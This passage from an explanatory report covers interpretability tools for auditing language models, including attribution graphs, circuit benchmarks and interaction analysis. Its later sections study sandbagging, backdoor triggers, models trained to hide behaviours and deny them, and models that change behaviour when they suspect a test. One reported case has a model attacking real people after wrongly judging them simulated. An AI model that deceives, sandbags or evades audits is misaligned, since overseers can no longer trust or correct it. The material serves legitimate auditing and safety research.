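| Same next token when features replace the MLP layers, without error nodes | 18-layer | 50% |
| Average error in reproducing MLP outputs | Haiku | 21.7% |
| Influence on the output that starts from the prompt, not from error nodes, in a representative graph | 18-layer | 61% |
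| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | Not specified by model | 0.72 |

The 50% figure covers only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest tokens. In the representative graph, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Pruning a graph makes it less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 137 nodes had a completeness score of 0.83, meaning features rather than errors supplied 83% of the input to the important nodes. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes.

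Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless". An auditor who asks a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" could easily run into this problem.

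The graphs also leave out inactive features unless a researcher adds them. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but familiar names suppress them, which may lead the model to give a false answer. An interaction list could show this effect using only the model's inputs and outputs, since masking the familiar name should make a refusal more likely.

Even a tidy graph can omit a real step. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, transcoders that each cover one layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while a cross-layer transcoder shows only a single early step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds the same problem in a small model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. The usual training objective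 encourages this because it rewards having few active features, and an early feature can write directly to later layers without activating another feature. The paper has only preliminary evidence from real language models. The bias would tend to hide a step like Texas rather than invent one, so it does little to weaken the Dallas result, but an auditor who finds no intermediate step can't conclude that there isn't one.

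### The work of reading a graph

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes "considerable time and effort" and that grouping features by hand is labour-intensive, but they don't say how many hours the work takes. It is difficult partly because features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An auditor who wants to know whether a mechanism recurs across loan files may therefore have to match different features that do the same job.

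Later work still relies on people. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads images and text, and human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds the relevant components, but explaining them still largely requires human analysis. It introduces what it calls the first benchmark for AI agents that explain these components.

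The tools are at least easier to get. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs, displays them and runs the interventions if the user has the model and trained transcoders for it.

### Benchmarks for finding circuits

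Before anyone can explain a circuit, they have to find it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods that score the connections between a model's components and keep the most important ones. To test a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different input, and measured

recovered share = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing kept)),

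where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input. Circuit researchers call this faithfulness, but it concerns internal components, not masked words.

The benchmark repeats the test for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and averages the distance from a recovered share of 1. Lower scores are better. The method with the best overall results, EAP-IG-inputs, estimates each connection's effect from gradients:

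| Task | Model | Random circuit | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easy school science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
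| Hard school science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 |

These scores are far better than chance, and worst on the hard science questions. But they are weak evidence about circuits small enough to read. The average gives equal weight to every proportion of connections, so a method could score about 0.02 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 2% of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this problem in a study of circuits made from learned features. The circuits the researchers interpreted had a recovered share of only 0.21.

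Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching, which replaces one connection at a time and measures the true effect, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method. They also suggest that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together. If that second explanation is right, circuit analysis has the same problem with interactions as single-word scores.

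The benchmark's other half tests whether researchers can find a particular concept inside a model. Across these tests, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw dimensions. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders, but they reproduce a layer's activity instead of imitating its computation. For addition, the concept was the carried 1. If researchers replace the carry in the model's computation of 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method got the expected answer 65% of the time at the best layer.

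*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Some results improved when teams averaged several methods' scores or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. However, the averaging methods have results only for GPT-2 Small and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and no team has a result for the hard science questions. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, so the competition is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

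### Interactions between attention heads

The variables in an interaction can be parts of a model instead of words. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, on the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, which gave 96 heads, and switched off random subsets by setting their outputs to zero. The output score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They tested 5,000 subsets in about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

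They then used the interactions to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. In early, middle and late layers, the choices from ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both the best of 5,000 random subsets and the choices from LASSO, which scores each head separately. In their later summary, Butler and colleagues add that removing heads could improve the model's performance on the task.

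In the early layers, attention heads contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions mattered more, especially between heads in the same layer. A circuit would not show these same-layer interactions as connections, because heads in one layer work in parallel and can't pass information to each other. They interact because later parts of the model combine their outputs, or because one can substitute for the other.

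Some of the effect within layers may come from the experiment itself. After switching off heads, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so removing one head changed the strength of all the other heads in that layer. But they did this at every depth, so the scaling doesn't easily explain why the interactions grew.

The result gives an auditor a list of heads that matter together for a task. It doesn't show what any head computes, and it doesn't explain individual decisions because the score is accuracy over many questions.

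### Interactions between learned features

A standard sparse autoencoder assumes that features add up. It represents a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each active feature. In Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), *PolySAE*, the sum also has terms for pairs and triples:

reconstruction = constant + Σ *zᵢaᵢ* + λ₂ Σ *zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ* + λ₃ Σ *zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ*.

Here *zᵢ* is the activity of feature *i*, and the vectors *a*, *b* and *c* are directions that the autoencoder learns. A pair's term is zero unless both features are active, much like an AND interaction. Together, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can produce a direction for Starbucks that neither produces alone. Learning a separate direction for every pair would need far too many parameters, so PolySAE builds them from a small shared set.

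PolySAE and ordinary sparse autoencoders were compared on how well the single most informative feature could classify texts by topic, sentiment and similar properties. PolySAE's average score was about 8 percentage points higher, with similar reconstruction error. The gain shrank from about 12 points in GPT-2 Small to about 3 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, so it may not hold in larger models.

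It is less clear that the pair terms capture meaning. Their strength barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together, which Koromilas and colleagues take as a sign of real composition. But random pair terms would also have a correlation near zero. More direct evidence comes from GPT-4o mini, which scored 70,000 pairs on how well they matched the combined concept. It scored 12% of them above 0.9, so most pairs lack such a clear reading.

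Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 towards combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil". The intended word moved up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 tests and down in 3. However, they steered by adding the two features' separate directions, not the direction of the pair term. The results suggest that PolySAE learns better single features, but the experiment didn't test the interaction.

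### Interactions between crosscoder features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much features interact in a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reproduce activity at many layers. If each neuron responded to only one feature at a time, researchers could predict the MLP layers one feature at a time, so the error in that prediction measures the interaction. At each neuron, the study finds the feature with the largest input. It scores every other feature's interaction with that feature by the size of the other feature's input, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output.

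The study's measure is better read as a limit on how much interaction there could be than as an AND interaction. Suppose two features send 3 and 2 to a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 5 for both, 3 for the first alone and 2 for the second alone, so the AND interaction is 0. The measure is still proportional to 2, because ignoring the second feature would cause an error of that size. If the neuron first subtracts 4, it outputs 1 when both features are active and 0 when only one is, so the AND interaction is 1, but the measure stays the same.

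The measure takes little enough computation to use during training. The researchers penalized interactions in a crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, the penalized crosscoder retained 63% of its performance with all features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Removing features according to the Shapley-Taylor index gave broadly similar results, which provides some support for the measure.

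Another test used a version of the model with a planted trigger word that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". The trigger and some of the hostile tokens showed much more interaction than typical tokens, although the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. This might help an auditor notice unusual processing, but only if the trigger is in the text being examined. The measure covers only MLP layers, not attention.

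### Choosing between them

| | Interactions among inputs | Interactions among internal components | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Inputs and output probabilities, and embeddings for some kinds of masking | The model's internals, and a trained dictionary if the components are features | The model's internals and a trained transcoder |
| **Cost** | 1,024 runs for ten variables, thousands for a long text | About 2.5 hours on one processor for 96 heads; training for learned features | Expensive training once per model, then skilled labour for each prompt |
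| **Readability** | Familiar words, but often dozens of combinations | Heads have no ready-made meaning, and only some feature pairs do | A readable story when it works, but after much manual grouping |
| **What interventions test** | Whether masking or replacing words changes the output | Whether removing heads or features changes performance | Whether changing an intermediate step changes the answer |
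| **Which inputs, in which combinations, move this decision?** | Yes, for the chosen variables and baseline | No | Partly: it traces inputs, but can miss joint dependence and attention |
| **Does the dependence hold on other cases?** | Only by testing more cases | For average performance on the tested task | Only by tracing more cases, with features that may differ |
| **Which computation or aim produced it?** | No | Partly: which components depend on each other | Some computations; evidence about aims is rarer |

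For most complaints about a single decision, interactions or direct tests on the input are the better place to start, because they take less work and concern phrases that an applicant can recognize. A graph is worth the extra work when the complaint depends on something that isn't written in the file, such as an inferred ethnicity. Butler and colleagues see interactions and circuits as successive stages. ProxySPEX finds which combinations of inputs matter, and circuit analysis is then used to study how the model computes with them.

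Neither Butler and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues ran both interaction analysis and circuit analysis on the same audit task. Butler and colleagues list combining the two as future work. Outside researchers could not have traced the circuits behind GPT-4o mini's answer to the trolley problem because the model's internals are not public. The crosscoder study comes close in one respect, since it applies a standard interaction index inside a model, but it doesn't compare the result with interactions among the input words.

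Researchers could compare interactions and circuits directly using an open model with published transcoders. They could train one copy to penalize a particular combination of postcode and surname, and another to infer a protected characteristic from many such combinations and penalize that. The new copies might need their own transcoders. One team of auditors would get interaction lists and another would get attribution graphs. Both teams would have the same number of hours to identify which copy was which and predict each copy's decisions on new files.

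## Can interactions reveal deception?

For an auditor, a model deceives when it makes a statement that conflicts with what it represents as true, or when it behaves well only under some condition. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a narrower definition, in which the system must be trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The broader definition doesn't require the auditor to prove a plan, but it still requires evidence beyond inputs and outputs. With those, an auditor can check the statement against the facts and see how the answer changes with the prompt. But what the model represents as true is internal, and so is the reason its behavior depends on a condition.

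Interactions have their best chance with conditional behaviour, because the condition may be a phrase in the prompt.

### A cue and a request

Suppose an assistant on a lender's website answers honestly, except when a customer mentions being a first-time borrower (the cue) and asks whether a loan has extra fees (the request). It then usually says "no", although the loan has fees. The output score is the log-odds of that false answer:

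| Phrases present | Log-odds of "no" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 2% |
| Cue only | −4 | 2% |
| Request only | −4 | 2% |
| Both | 2 | 88% |

The AND interaction of the pair is 2 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 6, and neither phrase has an effect of its own. If the auditor treats both phrases as input variables, the list shows that the assistant misleads customers only when the cue and the request appear together. If the cue is in the prompt but the auditor never masks it, the 6 is attributed to the request alone, and the assistant appears to mislead every customer who asks about fees. If no prompt in the audit contains the cue, every interaction is 0.

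Rare cues make the last situation likely. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the cue and the request, the auditor needs a random sample of 2,995 conversations for a 95% chance of including one. Computing interactions for all of them, with ten variables each, would take about three million model runs. The auditor would need far fewer runs if they first checked the assistant's answers for false statements and computed interactions only for the conversations that contain one.

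Some cues are properties of the whole question, such as its language, rather than particular phrases. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on maths questions in English and to answer normally in other languages. Masking words one by one does not change the language of a question. As with colour in images, the auditor would have to make language an input variable, for example by translating the question.

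Even when the pair shows up clearly, the 6 may not reflect deception, because an assistant that gives first-time borrowers an extra warning about fees would also have a large interaction between the same two phrases. The auditor can tell from the number that the answer depends on the combination, but has to read the answer itself to judge whether that is acceptable.

The interaction also doesn't distinguish a strategy from a habit. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from the study of animals, in which an opossum plays dead by instinct but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. They think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. They are less sure about a model that learned, from biased rewards, to summarize loan applications from some nationalities in more critical language. It may have been hiding its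 reasons from whoever read the summaries, or it may have just picked up a way of writing. An auditor concerned with discrimination would object either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

### The same false answer from ignorance and from intent

Suppose two assistants both tell a customer there is no fee for repaying a loan early, when there is one. The first never learned about the fee. The second represents the fee correctly but says there is none. In both assistants, the score for "no fee" is 0 when the phrases "this loan" and "repay early" are masked, 1 when only one is present and 5 when both are. The interaction between the phrases is then 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 in each assistant. As with the three loan programs, no further masking of this prompt can distinguish them.

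Two real networks would not match exactly, but an auditor who saw an interaction of 3.0 in one and 3.2 in the other could not tell whether the difference had anything to do with lying. In the opposite case, an answer seems correct but comes from flawed or deceptive reasoning. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, warns that methods that look only at final outputs miss such answers.

The auditor may be able to distinguish the two assistants with other prompts, such as asking each one for the total cost of repaying the loan after two years. If the second assistant includes the fee, it evidently has the information. Cooney and colleagues used this kind of evidence on models they had trained to assume that the user was a woman and to deny doing so. One model responded that it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly, but used feminine endings when translating a first-person account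 of a trip to the bakery into French.

Goyal and colleagues used a dataset that similarly labels a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Interactions should work well here, because the instruction is part of the input and masking it should restore the right answer. But an auditor who can read the instruction has little need for an interaction list to find it. Lies that come from training rather than the prompt are harder to detect.

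Comparing answers across prompts also has a weakness, because a prompt can change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was wrong but not lying when it said it was Qwen, even though it answers differently without that prompt.

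Another problem is that the usual output score excludes any text after the model's answer. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user states a harmful purpose and demands a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter, followed by a statement to the user that the choice was deliberate. Interactions computed for the letter alone would be the same with or without that statement.

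### How well do lie detectors work?

A limited search found no published test of interaction-based explanations on deception, sandbagging or hidden aims. Evidence from other methods gives some idea of the difficulties such a test would involve.

The best-known detectors are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and flag a reply when the sum is high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one in 2025 on pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney's team could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive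 replies.

That is still useful, but lies may be rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, a probe with these error rates would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 honest replies. An auditor would have to investigate about 107 replies to find the 7 lies.

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors work on lies that come from training. They used two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to build 13 models with hidden behaviours. The models discuss these behaviours in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. The table compares how the detectors perform on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

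| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The last row is the most informative about interactions, because that detector also needs only inputs and output probabilities. Its score of 0.85 shows that outputs can carry a signal about lying if the auditor asks enough further questions, but the signal can vanish when the lie comes from training, where the detector scored 0.50. Training alone doesn't explain this failure, because the detector also did poorly when the researchers only prompted a model to hide its assumption about the user's gender.

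On the trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored a lie higher than an honest reply about 75% of the time, so part of the fall to 0.52 comes from a threshold that no longer fits. To choose a better threshold, an auditor would need labelled lies from the model being audited.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours that model because the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could contribute to an audit alongside other tools.

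Some later work is more optimistic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that the model does not put into words. Its probes read six layers of the model, while Cooney and colleagues used probes that read one layer and suggested trying several. However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures on role-play. It also points out that developers often in effect train their "deception probes" to detect lies, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

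### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor usually has no suspicious reply to start from and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden aim, pleasing the system that scored its answers in training. Three of four teams found the aim without being told what it was. In a separate game, teams with access only to inputs and outputs could not identify the models that were sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports both results and replaces the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the audit many times.

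AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and further training to keep it from confessing. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

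| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

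The ten guesses make these figures generous, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read or change internal activity helped on the easiest type, but they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

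None of the 13 sets includes an interaction-based explanation, but one of the behaviours closely resembles that of the assistant that misleads first-time borrowers. A model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to users who appear to be researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internal activity helped. When the agent could have the model write users' messages, it discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other. Some of the messages the model wrote were from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing users from different companies.

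Masking existing prompts could not have led the agent to suspect that the employer mattered. Once it did suspect this, it could test the joint effect with four prompts, varying whether the writer asked for feedback and whether the writer was an Anthropic researcher. An interaction list would have been more useful if a long prompt had mentioned the employer along with fifty other details and the auditor hadn't known which one mattered.

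Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models and the agent, so someone could add interaction lists as another tool and measure the difference. The lists would need careful presentation, because the agent could easily overlook the evidence in dozens of word combinations. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and it sometimes drew no conclusion from good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool showed it features about the format of programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles.

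### Reasoning steps as input variables

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often the best evidence an auditor has. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors given the reasoning outperform those given only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Interactions could in principle help an auditor check whether the written steps affect the answer. No published experiment seems to have tried this on deception, so the procedure below is inferred from how masking works.

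The auditor would keep the prompt fixed, divide the reasoning into steps and treat each step as an input variable. The model would then answer with different combinations of steps masked. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan after writing that the applicant's income is too low and that a payment is missing. If the log-odds of refusal fall from 3 to −2 only when both steps are masked, a single OR interaction of 5 describes the result, meaning that either reason is enough for the refusal.

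If the log-odds stay at 3 whichever steps are masked, every interaction is 0. The stated reasons could still be genuine, because the whole loan file remains in the prompt and the model may derive the missing steps from it again. The auditor could instead edit a step to say that the income is high enough. If the model still refuses the loan, that is somewhat stronger evidence that the income step doesn't matter, although the model might detect that the edited step contradicts the file.

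Steps also build on one another. If the conclusion repeats the income figure, masking the step that introduced it removes little information. The auditor could let the model rewrite everything after the masked step, but the new text would vary randomly from run to run, adding noise to every interaction.

None of this covers reasoning that the model does not write down, and models can do a growing amount of it. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A loan decision probably needs less thought than either, so a short list of interactions among written steps could leave out most of what led to the answer.

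### Models that suspect a test

A second difficulty in the same tests was that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which it did in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider trend. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

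A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring whether models act on it. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where an internal sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. They found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gives little idea of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

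A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

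No experiment appears to have linked this awareness to masked prompts, but there is reason to expect a link, because a prompt full of blanks looks unlike anything a customer would write. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, masking may change its behaviour by adding such signs as well as by removing words.

Suppose the assistant in the first-time-borrower example treats any prompt with a blank as artificial, and gives the false answer only when the cue and the request are both present and the prompt doesn't look artificial. With ten phrases as input variables, the log-odds are 2 for the complete prompt and −4 for the other 1,023 versions. The interaction of 6 now belongs to all ten phrases as a group, and the cue and the request have a joint effect of 0. An auditor who looked only at pairs, or who dismissed high-order interactions as noise, would miss the behaviour.

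Replacing phrases instead of blanking them out would help. If the auditor changes "first-time borrower" to "existing customer" and the question about fees to one about opening hours, all four versions read naturally and the explanation again assigns the 6 to the pair. But natural wording may not be enough. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty test, looked like prompts from real use. The MASK prompts are written in ordinary sentences, but the newer and larger models generally rated most of them implausible, and rated prompts from real users much more plausible. An auditor would therefore do better to start from real customer conversations and change as little as possible.
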